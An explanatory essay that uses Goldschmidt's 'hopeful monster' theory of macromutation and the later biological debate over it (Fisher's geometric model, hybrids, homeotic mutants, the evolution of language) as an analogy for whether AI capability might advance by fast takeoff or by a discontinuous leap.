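# Goldschmidt's "hopeful monster" as an analogy for sudden leaps in AI capability

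## What Goldschmidt proposed and how it is compared with AI progress

The geneticist Richard Goldschmidt (1878–1958) used the term "hopeful monster" for a drastically changed mutant that happens to suit some way of life and could therefore found a new lineage. In *The Material Basis of Evolution* (1940), he argued that new kinds of organism arise in this way, by single large steps. Most biologists rejected the theory, though parts of it later returned in a weaker form. Some forecasters expect AI to advance similarly, with one design change taking a system from ordinary ability to something far beyond it. People who accept this forecast and people who doubt it can both cite Goldschmidt, though they draw opposite lessons from him.

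### Mutation, selection and new forms

An organism inherits genes, which lie along its chromosomes and influence how its body develops. A mutation is a heritable change in the genes or chromosomes. Many mutations have no effect, and most of the rest are harmful. Through natural selection, variants that help their carriers survive and reproduce become more common over generations, while harmful ones become rarer. Selection can only act on variants that mutation has already produced.

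By 1940 few geneticists doubted that mutation and selection could change a species, for example by making its members darker or hardier in the cold. Biologists call this microevolution. They still disagreed about whether the same process could explain macroevolution, the origin of new species and of larger groups such as flowering plants and vertebrates. The modern synthesis, which was then uniting Mendelian genetics with natural selection, explained macroevolution mainly as the sum of many small changes over a very long time. Goldschmidt accepted the account of change within a species but denied that it could explain macroevolution.

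### From moths to the gap between species

His doubts grew out of two decades of work on the gypsy moth, *Lymantria dispar*, first in Munich and then in Berlin. When he crossed moths from different regions, some of the offspring ranged between male and female, and he called them intersexes. He explained them with a general theory of how genes act, which Dietrich, Davis and Jacobs (2009), in *Homeotic Mutants and the Assimilation of Developmental Genetics into the Evolutionary Synthesis*, describe as a theory of rates. In this theory, a gene behaves like a catalyst that sets the speed of a reaction in the embryo. A trait develops normally only if the reaction yields enough product during a critical period. If there is too little product, the trait fails to appear, and if the product reaches its threshold at the wrong time, the trait appears in an altered form. A slight change of speed early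 in development might therefore have a very large effect on the adult.

The moths' regional races differed in heritable ways that suited their climates, such as the length of the winter rest, and Goldschmidt accepted that small mutations and selection had produced those differences. But he saw no race on its way to becoming a different species. He came to regard the races as blind alleys, meaning that a species could diversify into them indefinitely and remain the same species.

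Goldschmidt's 1940 argument starts from his work on moths. He held that small mutations accumulate and produce local races, but that "bridgeless gaps", with no chain of intermediate forms, separate one species from the next. He saw a species as an integrated system of reactions and thought that a new species needed a new system, which no number of small changes to the old one could produce. Some other kind of mutation therefore had to create the new system, which small mutations could then diversify. The weak point is the generalization from moths, since a few decades of collecting is a very short time in which to observe one species turning into another.

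Goldschmidt's second argument drew on how biologists classify animals. *Typological thinking* (Witteveen, 2018) quotes a passage in which he observes that all penguin genera share the penguin traits and differ only in lesser ones. He inferred that the penguin type must have evolved before the separate genera, and that the same held at every level up to the phylum, the broadest grouping of animals, so "the big categories existed first". If that were true, the largest differences would have arisen at the start, and evolution would have to proceed by saltation, meaning a large change in one generation or very few. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson found a logical slip in this argument, because any animal that belongs to a family also belongs to a genus and a species within it, so no family can exist before its first species.

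### Systemic mutations and developmental mutations

Goldschmidt proposed two kinds of mutation that could cross the gap. *From Hopeful Monsters to Homeotic Effects* (Dietrich 2000) treats them as distinct models, one based on the structure of the genetic material and the other on development. Both involve macromutation, a single mutation with a very large effect on the organism's form. Readers have often confused the two models, although their later reception differed greatly.

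The structural model rests on what Goldschmidt called systemic mutation. Most geneticists of his day followed Thomas Hunt Morgan in picturing genes as beads on a string, each with its own function. Goldschmidt distrusted this picture, partly because experiments had shown that a gene's effect can depend on its position on the chromosome. He went much further than the experiments and proposed that every mutation is a rearrangement and that the chromosome works as a hierarchy of larger and smaller units. A complete reshuffling of the chromosome's pattern would then create a new chemical system, which could affect development more than the sum of the separate changes and might produce a new species at once. Goldschmidt had no direct evidence that this had ever happened. As Dietrich and colleagues point out, he supported it by analogy with the developmental mutations, of which he had many examples.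 Modern genetics does not recognize systemic mutations in his sense.

The developmental model doesn't require such an unusual mechanism. Its best examples were homeotic mutants, in which one part of the body develops to resemble another. In 1915 Calvin Bridges, a member of Morgan's group, noticed fruit flies in which the small balancing organs behind the wings had become more like wings. The most extreme specimens looked like four-winged flies. In 1926 E. I. Balkaschina, working in Moscow, found flies with leg-like structures where the antennae should have been. This mutation, aristapedia, became Goldschmidt's favourite demonstration of how a small genetic change could have a large effect.

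Goldschmidt explained the aristapedia mutation as a change in timing. In a fly larva, legs and antennae each grow from a small disc of tissue. He proposed that when a chemical signal for "leg" spreads through the larva, the leg discs are normally mature enough to respond, but the antennal discs are not. The antennal discs respond to a later signal and become antennae. The mutation speeds up the antennal disc, so it is ready when the leg signal arrives and grows into a leg. In this account, the mutation doesn't need to carry instructions for building a leg, because the larva already has them.

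Werner Braun, a student of Goldschmidt's at Berkeley, tested part of this by transplanting discs between larvae. Mutant antennal discs still became legs inside normal hosts, and normal discs still became antennae inside mutant hosts. So the mutation had altered the disc itself and not the signal, as Goldschmidt expected, but the experiment could not show that it had altered the disc's speed of development. The evidence on speed was mixed. Claude Villee, another of his students, found that warmth could make a weak form of the mutation almost disappear, while cold strengthened it, which looks like an effect on relative speeds. But the flies were most sensitive to temperature on the fourth day, two days after the disc's fate was supposed to be settled. Geneticists have since largely abandoned Goldschmidt's account of developmental speeds, though the mutants are real.

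No one disputed them at the time. In 1933 Bridges and Theodosius Dobzhansky, later one of the architects of the modern synthesis, wrote that a single mutation could change even the most fundamental structures of an insect, but that flies of this kind were obviously not new species. Goldschmidt went further and argued that such a mutation could start a new species. One mutation "affecting the right process at the right moment can accomplish everything", he wrote, provided that the embryo could adjust to it. This condition matters because a displaced or altered organ also needs nerves, muscles and a blood supply to match, and a separate lucky mutation for each would be too unlikely. Goldschmidt proposed that embryos regulate themselves as they grow, and so fit the remaining parts around the change without further mutations.

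### The phrase and his own example

Goldschmidt introduced the phrase "hopeful monster" in a 1933 lecture at the Chicago World's Fair, later printed in *Science*, according to *Whence Hopeful Monsters?*, a short history from the National Center for Science Education in the United States. In his autobiography he recalled having spoken "half jokingly". The two words also appear together in a 1667 stage adaptation of *The Tempest*, where the monster Caliban is hopeful of a drink, but the sense is quite different and there is no sign that Goldschmidt took the phrase from there.

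The printed lecture also links the monsters to the developmental model, in which rare mutations change the rates of embryonic processes. According to the lecture, such a monster would "start a new evolutionary line if fitting into some empty environmental niche". A niche is a way of life that an environment can support.

Goldschmidt illustrated this condition in his 1940 book with the Manx cat, which has little or no tail because a mutation has fused its tail vertebrae. He considered the cat just a monster, since the change opens no new way of life to it. He then imagined the same mutation in *Archaeopteryx*, a feathered Jurassic animal that had a long bony tail with feathers down both sides. If those bones were shortened and fused, the feathers would grow from almost one point and spread out as a fan. Goldschmidt argued that this shape was a great improvement for flight. One genetic step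 would have brought the animal's tail much closer to that of a modern bird.

Since the mutation is of the same kind in both animals, the second monster must be hopeful because *Archaeopteryx* already had feathers and would have benefited from flying better. The example is a thought experiment, and Goldschmidt had no fossil of the mutant. In it, one mutation rearranges parts that had already evolved, rather than building a complicated organ from nothing in a single generation, as hostile summaries sometimes imply he proposed. Modern usage has kept the element of chance. Theißen (2006), in *The proper place of hopeful monsters in evolutionary biology*, defines hopeful monsters as organisms with a profoundly changed form that have the potential to establish a new lineage, whether or not they do so.

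### Takeoff and discontinuity

The corresponding debate about AI concerns takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A takeoff is fast if it is too short for society to respond well. A discontinuity is a single step in a measured quantity that is far larger than expected from the earlier trend. People often call both "sudden", which causes a good deal of confusion.

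Two invented series of scores illustrate the difference. They come from two AI systems that take the same test at regular intervals, and the test has no maximum score.

| Interval | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
| System B | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 33 | 34 | 35 |

System A doubles its score at every interval. If the intervals are months, it improves 64-fold in half a year. Yet every step follows the trend, so anyone who noticed the doubling after the first few tests could have predicted the remaining scores. System B gains one point at a time, except between the third and fourth intervals, when it gains twenty. That gain would have taken twenty intervals at its usual pace, so it is a large discontinuity. But B finishes at only three and a half times its starting score, and if its intervals are decades, its overall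 progress is not fast.

A's last step is worth 320 points, sixteen times B's jump, but it does not count as a discontinuity because discontinuities are measured by distance from the trend, not by the size of the step. The choice of trend therefore matters. A forecaster who drew a straight line through A's first two scores would expect a final score of 70 and be badly surprised by 640, although nothing abrupt had happened. The frequency of testing also matters, because someone who saw only A's first and last scores could not tell six doublings from one leap.

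Goldschmidt claimed that the decisive change in evolution happens in a single step. He did not claim that evolution is fast overall, and a hopeful monster might appear once in a million years.

### Two uses of the analogy

The phrase "hopeful monster" is rare in writing about AI, though the reasoning behind it is common. No prominent text on takeoff names Goldschmidt or describes a future AI system as a hopeful monster. The phrase does appear on one online forum where AI is a constant subject, but in an exchange about biological evolution. A commenter linked hopeful monsters with punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species change little for long periods and then quickly, in geological terms, when new species form. When challenged for references, the commenter conceded the mistake and admitted to not knowing Goldschmidt's work. The two uses below therefore restate, in Goldschmidt's terms,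 arguments that people make about AI in other words.

Supporters of the analogy say that one design change could produce a new kind of mind. An AI system's architecture and training procedure stand in for the genes, training for the growth of the embryo, and the trained system for the adult. A developer might alter a few lines of the training procedure, much as aristapedia alters the timing of one disc, and get a system that differs in kind from its predecessor. Supporters of sudden leaps often cite the modest biological differences between humans and chimpanzees as a precedent. They would do better to borrow Goldschmidt's developmental model than his systemic one, because only the developmental model was supported by real mutants. That model also requires that the abilities the change releases already be present in some form, as the feathers were, and that the rest of the system be able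 to adjust.

A critic uses the same history as a warning. Goldschmidt could not see how small steps would cross the gap between species, so he decided that there must have been a leap, and he persuaded few of his colleagues. On this view, people repeat a discredited theory when they predict a leap in AI because they cannot see how today's systems would gradually become far more capable. The criticism is fair when a forecast's only support is that the intermediate stages are hard to imagine. It does not apply to a forecast of fast but continuous progress, such as one that expects AI to follow the scores of System A month after month, though that forecast may still be wrong.

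## Why biologists rejected the theory and which parts survived

Dobzhansky objected to the hopeful monster in 1937, when Goldschmidt had published only the lecture. A mutation that transforms an animal and leaves it healthy must be very rare, and the mutant then has to find a mate. *Transgressive Hybrids as Hopeful Monsters* (Dittrich-Reed and Fitzpatrick, 2012) quotes his complaint that the idea would "overtax one's credulity". Other biologists objected that nobody had found a systemic mutation and that ordinary mutations were enough to produce new species. They also had a mathematical argument from 1930 that large random changes are nearly always harmful.

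### The search for a mate

Suppose that one birth in a million produced a particular monster, and that it could breed only with another of its kind. If animals paired at random, about one couple in a trillion would consist of two such monsters. Finding a mate would be easier if the monster could breed with ordinary members of its species. About half of its offspring would then show a dominant mutation, which needs only one copy to take effect. A recessive mutation needs two copies, so it would not show again until two descendants who carried it happened to mate.

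The objection is strongest against systemic mutation, which was supposed to create a new species in a single step. Members of different species usually cannot produce fertile young together, so the more completely the mutation succeeded, the fewer mates its carrier would have. By contrast, a fruit fly with legs in place of antennae is still a fruit fly and can in principle breed with others.

### Ordinary mutations and new species

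Geneticists have found many chromosome rearrangements, but none that worked as Goldschmidt's systemic mutations were supposed to. Crosses between related species also count against the idea. If a new species had a wholly new reaction system, its differences from its relatives should not be traceable to separate genetic factors, yet they often are. The fruit fly *Drosophila sechellia*, for example, lives on a fruit that is normally toxic to flies. Orr (1999), in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, describes a study that used 15 markers across the fly's genome to search for the source of its resistance. At least five genetic factors contributed, while large regions of the chromosomes had no effect.

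Dobzhansky and Hermann Muller worked out how ordinary mutations could create the barrier between species. In a simple example, a mountain range divides a population with the genes *aabb*. On one side a mutation *A* replaces *a*, and on the other side *B* replaces *b*. Each mutation is harmless where it spreads, so both populations stay fertile. But *A* and *B* have never occurred in the same animal, and they may work badly together. If the populations meet again, their hybrids carry both and may be sterile or die young. A barrier can therefore form between two populations without any animal differing much from its parents.

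The model answers Goldschmidt's point about "bridgeless gaps" between species. The missing intermediates were earlier members of each population's own line of descent, so comparing living species won't reveal them. The model shows that small changes can produce new species, but not that they always did.

### Fisher's geometric argument

The mathematical argument came from Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics. An organism must suit its surroundings in many ways at once, so a random change that improves one trait is likely to make others worse. Fisher expressed this idea geometrically in no more than a page, according to Tenaillon (2014) in *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*.

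In the model, each independent trait is one axis of a space, so an organism with *n* traits is a point in *n* dimensions. The optimum is the point with the best combination of traits for the present environment. The organism starts at a distance *d* from the optimum, and a mutation moves it a distance *r* in a random direction. The mutation helps if it brings the organism closer to the optimum, which means the organism must land inside the sphere that is centred on the optimum and passes through the starting point.

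Nearly half of all directions lead inside the sphere for a very short step, because the surface is almost flat at that scale. A longer step can start into the sphere but pass through it and end outside. A step longer than 2*d*, the sphere's diameter, always ends outside.

The number of traits matters because most of a random step in many dimensions is sideways movement, which takes the organism away from the optimum. To make up for it, the part of the step that points towards the optimum must be longer than *r*²/2*d*. That part averages zero, and its typical size is only *r*/√*n*. Dividing the required length by the typical length gives *r*√*n*/2*d*, which is how many standard deviations above average the direction of the step must be. For more than about ten traits, the probability that a mutation helps is therefore

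P ≈ 1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*d*)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value.

With 25 traits and a distance of 1, the probability P that a mutation helps is about 0.40 for a mutation of size 0.1, 0.16 for size 0.4 and 0.006 for size 1. A mutation of size 1 could take the organism to the optimum only if it pointed in exactly the right direction. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (2016) turns this result into a rule of thumb that a mutation should be no larger than about *d*/√*n* to have a fair chance of helping, where *d* is the distance to the optimum and *n* is the number of traits. That is a fifth of the distance for 25 traits and a hundredth for 10,000.

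The founders of the modern synthesis repeatedly cited Fisher's result, and it is still the clearest reason to doubt that a random leap would succeed. But it depends on the assumption that mutations have no preferred direction, which Goldschmidt could have disputed because he thought that embryos adjust their other parts around a change. If they do, a large mutation moves the organism in a direction that development has already made workable, and its odds are better than Fisher's formula implies. Finding out how much better would require studying embryos, because it can't be worked out from Fisher's geometry.

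### How Kimura and Orr corrected Fisher

In 1983 the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that Fisher had calculated how often mutations help but not how often the helpful ones spread. A new mutation begins in a single individual, and chance usually eliminates it even if it is useful. A mutation that improves its carrier's reproductive success by 1% has only about a 2% chance of spreading through the population, and one that brings a bigger improvement has a better chance. Kimura concluded that mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation.

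The table below shows this for 25 traits, at two distances from the optimum. The last two columns give P times *r*, a crude index of how much mutations of each size contribute. The index assumes that mutations of all three sizes are equally common and that a helpful mutation's chance of spreading is proportional to its size.

| Mutation size *r* | P at *d* = 1 | P at *d* = 4 | *r* × P at *d* = 1 | *r* × P at *d* = 4 |
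|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.063 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.27 | 0.006 | 0.27 |

The medium mutation contributes most close to the optimum, where the large one hardly matters, but the large one contributes most at four times the distance. Small mutations are probably much more common in nature, which would shift the balance back towards them, but distance still matters. Tenaillon describes experiments on viruses that infect bacteria, in which up to 20% of mutations were beneficial in very unfit strains, while researchers detected no beneficial mutations in fit strains. *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* describes a similar result in bacteria whose protein-making machinery had been damaged to different degrees. The populations that were least fit at the start gained an average of two mutations each in that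 machinery, while three groups with milder damage gained none.

H. Allen Orr then modelled a population taking successive steps towards the optimum. Each successful mutation brings the population closer, so the next one tends to be smaller. In 1998 he found that the step sizes follow a nearly exponential distribution, with a few large steps and many small ones. His 1999 simulations started populations with 25 traits at a distance of 1 from the optimum, with mutations that averaged 0.1 in size. The pattern held whether he stopped the populations 75%, 90% or 95% of the way to the optimum. In his earlier work, the largest step was on average far larger than Fisher's argument had implied.

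These steps are large only by Fisher's standards. In one approximation Tenaillon gives for cases where helpful mutations are very rare, the average successful mutation removes 4/*n* of the organism's remaining shortfall in fitness, where *n* is the number of traits. That is 16% for 25 traits and 0.4% for 1,000.

Orr's sequence from large steps to small ones also requires a fixed optimum. Maxwell and Sober (2023), in *Gradualism, Natural Selection, and the Randomness of Mutation*, argue that after the optimum shifts substantially, there is no longer good reason to expect only small steps. Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014), in *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, modelled a steadily moving optimum and found that complex organisms adapt by larger steps than simple ones, the reverse of the usual result. In their model, a mutation's total effect grows with the number of traits,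 which may explain part of the difference.

### Gould's defence and the replies

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould defended Goldschmidt in a 1977 magazine essay, "The Return of Hopeful Monsters". According to a short summary by Corliss (1978), Gould thought the key lay in changes to genes that control embryonic development, and he did not expect any reorganization of the genes to produce a whole wing at once. He defended Goldschmidt's developmental model but dropped systemic mutation. In a second essay, in 1980, his hopeful monsters were the homeotic fruit flies, according to The Scientist's *Stephen Jay Gould*.

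Brian Charlesworth, Russell Lande and Montgomery Slatkin replied for the population geneticists in 1982. Dittrich-Reed and Fitzpatrick cite this reply among the work that reaffirmed that conventional population genetics could explain new species and forms, and that exposed flaws in the alternatives. Charlesworth also reviewed the 1982 reprint of Goldschmidt's book, which had an introduction by Gould, under the title *Hopeful Monsters Cannot Fly*.

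After the biologist Olivia Judson wrote that the hopeful monster was making a comeback, the geneticist Jerry Coyne made the case against it for a general audience in *Hopeless Monsters* (2008). He accused her of a "macromutationist fallacy", which is to infer that because a single mutation changes a trait within one species, a single mutation also explains a difference in that trait between species. Judson had suggested that vultures might have lost their head feathers through one mutation, since some mutant chickens have bare heads. Coyne answered that one might as well attribute the difference in size between humans and chimpanzees to the mutation that causes human dwarfism. He argued that mutations of this kind almost always have harmful side effects, and that their carriers survive mainly because people look after them.

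This is a strong objection to reasoning from mutants alone, but it doesn't settle what crosses between species will show. Coyne wanted more such crosses, and he didn't strictly follow Fisher. In 1992 he and Orr had argued that the case for small mutations was overstated. Discover's *The genetics of adaptation, mutations of large effect?* summarizes the resulting position that Goldschmidt's view was untenable but Fisher's was too extreme.

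### Punctuated equilibrium and saltation

Gould and Niles Eldredge had proposed punctuated equilibrium in 1972. People often confuse this theory, which is about the pace of evolution, with Gould's separate defence of Goldschmidt. Suppose a shell becomes 20% larger over 20,000 years, with one generation a year. The average change per generation is about a thousandth of one percent, too little to notice. But in rocks that record ten million years, the episode occupies 0.2% of the sequence and looks like a jump. *Punctuated equilibria* describes such events as "geologically instantaneous, even if tolerably continuous in ecological time". This is not saltation, because no shell differs much from its parents. In the terms introduced earlier for AI, punctuated equilibrium describes fast change without a discontinuity.

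Gould is partly to blame for the confusion. By Coyne's account, he proposed in 1980 that macromutations could explain the jumps in the fossil record, and in 1993 he and Eldredge denied ever having suggested saltation. The 1972 theory of punctuated equilibrium is much less controversial among geneticists. Why Evolution Is True's *Punctuated equilibrium is dead; long live the Modern Synthesis* (2021) recalls that most of them were willing to accept an uneven pace of evolution if the fossils showed it, and that the idea was compatible with natural selection. They argued more about whether the fossils did show it, since missing layers of rock can make a gradual change look abrupt.

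Some biologists also use "saltational" for change that is merely fast. Rubinoff and Le Roux (2008), in *Evidence of Repeated and Independent Saltational Evolution*, apply it to a sphinx moth that mimics a bumblebee while its close relatives have stayed mostly green. They estimate that the mimic split from its nearest relative about 5.5 million years ago, which is ample time for the change to have happened in small steps. They did not identify a mutation behind it.

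### Modern cases of large change

The best evidence for single genes of large effect comes from wild populations and from crosses between species. When marine threespine sticklebacks colonized fresh water, changes in the gene *EDA* reduced their body armour and changes in *PitX* removed their pelvic spines. These large changes to the fish's defences helped their carriers, but they reduced or removed structures without building any, and the fish are still sticklebacks. Monkeyflowers come closer to what Coyne asked for. Orr describes crosses between two species that differ in 12 floral features, eight of them by more than seven standard deviations. A few genetic factors of large effect explained much of the difference, and many small ones probably contributed too.

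Homeotic mutants are the cases most similar to Goldschmidt's own. Günter Theißen has studied a variety of shepherd's purse, a common weed, that grows stamens where its petals should be. The variety grows in the wild, so a homeotic change need not be fatal in nature. The variety has not founded a major new group, and the argument that similar mutants did so in the distant past rests on comparisons between living plants and animals. Theißen accepts that evolution is usually gradual. He suggests that successful monsters might appear less than once in a million years in any lineage and still account for some new body plans.

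Goldschmidt's book also cited the axolotl, a Mexican salamander that keeps its gills and lives in water all its life, while related tiger salamanders change into land animals. A dose of thyroid hormone can make an axolotl change too, which suggested that a single blocked step had produced a new way of life. Later crosses with tiger salamanders traced much of the difference to one region of the genome. But *Microarray analysis of a salamander hopeful monster reveals transcriptional signatures* (Page, Boley and colleagues, 2010) compared gene activity in the brains of the two species' larvae and found that 409 of 1,320 genes differed, with many differences beginning well before the tiger salamanders started to change. One early mutation could have altered all those genes indirectly, or many mutations could have accumulated over time, and the measurements don't distinguish between these explanations.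 In either case, the axolotl's adult form was not new, because its ancestors already had it as larvae.

Hybrids can avoid the mate problem. Suppose two populations have the genes *AAbb* and *aaBB*, but this time *A* and *B* work well together. The first hybrids are all *AaBb*. If they breed with one another and the two genes sit on different chromosomes, one in 16 of their offspring will be *AABB*, a combination that breeds true. A thousand offspring would include about 62 of them, so each has plenty of possible mates. Dittrich-Reed and Fitzpatrick consider this perhaps the most likely route to sudden change in a whole population, and their examples include hybrid sunflowers that thrive in extreme habitats. The new form doesn't require a macromutation, because it combines ordinary mutations that had already undergone selection separately.

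Polyploid plants, which have extra sets of chromosomes, show that a new species can arise in one generation. A hybrid between two plant species is often sterile because its chromosomes have no matching partners. If the whole set doubles, every chromosome gains a partner and the plant becomes fertile, but it usually cannot produce fertile offspring with either parent species. Many plants can fertilize themselves, so one individual may be enough to start the new species. However, the new species may look much like its parents, whereas Goldschmidt expected a new species and a new body form to arise together.

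### Current opinion

Biologists today generally accept that mutations can have large effects, but few defend Goldschmidt's claim that single mutations create the major groups. They still disagree about how often adaptation depends on large mutations. Milligan, Hayward and Sella (2025), in *When should adaptation arise from a polygenic response*, describe the question as unanswered since Darwin's day. Biologists know of hundreds of large-effect adaptations across many species, but these are much easier to detect than thousands of tiny changes, so their number is weak evidence of which kind is more common. Human genetics offers indirect support for adaptation through many small changes. Estimates of the number of variants that influence a trait range from a few thousand for simple blood measurements to more than 100,000 for height. With so many variants available, a population could adapt through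 slight changes in how common each one is, although biologists still lack direct evidence that this happens.

Milligan and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out when a large mutation would spread through a population. In the model, a population is well adapted until the optimum for a trait, such as body size, suddenly shifts. A mutation that changes the trait by more than twice the shift overshoots so far that selection acts against it from the start, which is Fisher's argument in one dimension. A smaller one may begin to spread, but to keep spreading it has to reach about half of the population's gene copies before the average trait value gets close to the new optimum. This is more likely if the shift is large or if the population has little other variation in the trait. Otherwise, many small variants bring the population to the optimum first, and selection then removes the large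 mutation.

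## The argument from human evolution to a sudden leap in AI

The argument that humans are a precedent for a sudden leap in AI has five steps:

1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms.
2. Human and chimpanzee brains still share a basic design.
3. Humans nevertheless have vastly more power over the world.
4. So a small change in the design of a brain can bring a huge gain in power.
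5. A small change in the design of an AI system could do the same.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) sets out the evolutionary evidence in detail. Human brains, he wrote, are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains but have nearly the same gross anatomy. Humans reached the Moon without an extra module for engineering, he and Nate Soares add in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

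The two texts differ on which change mattered most. In 2013 Yudkowsky credited most of the gap to better algorithms, or better ways of processing information. He reasoned that evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so humans would probably have appeared much sooner if a bigger brain had been enough. The supplement gives more weight to brain size. In AI, better algorithms correspond to inventing a new method, and a bigger brain corresponds to buying more computer chips.

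Few people dispute the first three steps. The fourth compares two living species, but all the species that once linked them are extinct. The comparison is like judging System A, in the earlier example, by only its first and last scores.

### Whether humans arose by saltation

Yudkowsky read the fossil record as showing that brains grew at a steady or slightly increasing rate, and he and Soares write that the changes in the human line were not sudden.

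He also argued from theory that there was no time to build a complicated new kind of brain from scratch after humans and chimpanzees split. If mutation *B* helps only animals that already have mutation *A*, selection cannot favour *B* until *A* is common, so the two must spread one after the other. By a standard formula, a mutation that improves reproductive success by 3% takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees, which is enough for a few hundred such steps in a row, although many unrelated mutations could spread at the same time.

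Yudkowsky himself claimed that these small improvements kept producing useful gains. By his figures, about 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, and *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If each advance in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the second interval should have been far longer than the first. Brain size also supports his claim. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had stopped being useful, better algorithms would have led to smaller brains that did the same work with less energy, but brains grew. These are rough inferences, since nobody can measure how much intelligence each stage added, but they don't depend on a macromutation.

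### One mutation for language

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick have proposed a real saltation in human evolution. They hold that the core of language is a single operation, Merge, which combines two items into a set. Merge turns "the" and "book" into {the, book}, then adds "bought" to give {bought, {the, book}}, and can continue without limit. In *All or nothing*, Berwick and Chomsky (2019) argue that Merge appeared in one step, although many other steps in the evolution of language came before it.

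In a passage quoted in *The Social Origin of the Concept of Truth*, Chomsky places the origin of human language in the brain of one individual, whom he calls Prometheus. A New York Review of Books review of *Why Only Us*, Chomsky's 2016 book with Robert Berwick, describes the cause as a "minor mutation" some 80,000 years ago. That date depends on when people began to make symbolic objects. According to MIT News, possible early examples are engravings and beads from Blombos cave in South Africa, though Chomsky concedes that the record is thin.

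The proposal resembles Goldschmidt's developmental model in that a small genetic change has a very large effect because it acts on concepts the brain already had, as the tail mutation acted on feathers *Archaeopteryx* already had. The proposal also faces a version of the mate problem, because the first person with language would have had nobody to talk to. Chomsky answers that Merge was useful for private thought before anyone used it to communicate.

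Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, dispute that Merge arose in a single step. They suggest that people could at first only combine separate items, and later became able to reuse part of an existing combination, as when "what" moves to the front of a question. Berwick and Chomsky reply that each of these abilities is Merge with an added restriction, which would make the proposed earlier stages more complicated than the final one. Martins and Boeckx also point to growing evidence against a sudden cultural explosion about 100,000 years ago, which the single-mutation theory was meant to explain.

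*Why Only Us* also argued that there was too little time for several mutations to arise and spread. De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020) tested this argument mathematically in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*. They granted the theory's assumptions, including a window of about 100,000 years, a breeding population of at most about 15,000, and a mutation that works fully in a single copy and helps its carrier however rare it is. They then separately calculated the probability that a mutation of a given benefit occurs and the probability that it spreads to everyone once it has occurred.

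They measured benefit in extra offspring, so a benefit of 100% means twice as many. By their formula, a mutation that large has almost an even chance of spreading through the population once it occurs, more than five times the chance of a mutation with a 10% benefit. But it hardly ever occurs. They assumed that the benefits of helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/30, so the share with a benefit above *s* is e^(−30*s*). About one helpful mutation in 20 then has a benefit of at least 10%, one in 400 at least 20%, and one in ten trillion at least 100%. They based the average on a virus experiment that suggested a value between 1/53 and 1/37, and rounded it up to avoid a bias against large mutations.

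Finally, they ran simulations that added up successful mutations until the combined benefit reached 100%. A single mutation was extremely unlikely to be enough. With these values, the average successful mutation brings a benefit of about 6%, so a typical run needs about 16 of them. Almost every run included at least one mutation with a benefit of between 10% and 40%. De Boer and colleagues concluded that a moderate number of medium-sized mutations is the most likely route. They also found that a mutation's chance of spreading falls sharply if its benefit depends on how many others have it, as it would if language were useful mainly for conversation.

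This is a strong reply to the argument about time, but it does not show that Merge itself evolved in stages. The simulation treats the total benefit as something that many mutations can share, which Berwick and Chomsky deny. Its result also depends heavily on the exponential distribution, and nobody knows how well figures from a virus apply to humans. An extremely unlikely mutation may still have happened once, since only a species in which it happened could ask about it. But such a fluke would be a poor precedent for AI, because it would show that a leap of this kind is possible without showing that it is likely.

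### Thresholds crossed by small steps

A leap in power doesn't require a sudden, large genetic change. *If Anyone Builds It* compares intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases others that may split more. The outcome depends on how many new neutrons each one leads to on average. If the number is 0.99, about four neutrons remain after a thousand rounds for every 100,000 at the start. If it is 1.01, there are about 21,000 times as many as at the start. An engineer can move from the first case to the second by adding a little more uranium.

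Culture may have a similar threshold. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo cites experiments suggesting that the value of culture rises very steeply with the accuracy of copying. If a skill passes from person to person and each learner has a 90% chance of copying it correctly, the first mistake comes at the tenth learner on average. At 95% it comes at the 20th, and at 99% at the 100th. Slightly better memory or attention could therefore make knowledge last much longer, even if no single mutation improved either one by much.

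Of these accounts, only the single-mutation theory of language needs a macromutation. The arguments from larger brains, better algorithms and more accurate copying need only ordinary mutations that accumulate until they cross a threshold. If AI followed the single-mutation account, developers might change one part of a system and get a successor that differs in kind. If it followed the threshold accounts, each new system might improve on the last by the usual amount, until one of those improvements had enormous practical effects. Tests of the system's abilities might then show no discontinuity.

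The threshold version is more plausible as biology, but it is hard to use for forecasting. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows which threshold humans crossed or how close AI is to one. They also point out that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start.

### What evolution was selecting for

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts that human abilities grew very quickly but explains it differently. In a reply that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, he argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the accumulation of culture. A chimpanzee slightly better at any of these would have gained little, so simple changes that could have greatly improved these abilities went unused. Once the abilities began to matter, progress was fast because the easy improvements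 were still available. In terms of Fisher's model, chimpanzees were far from the optimum for technology, and large steps are more likely to help at that distance.

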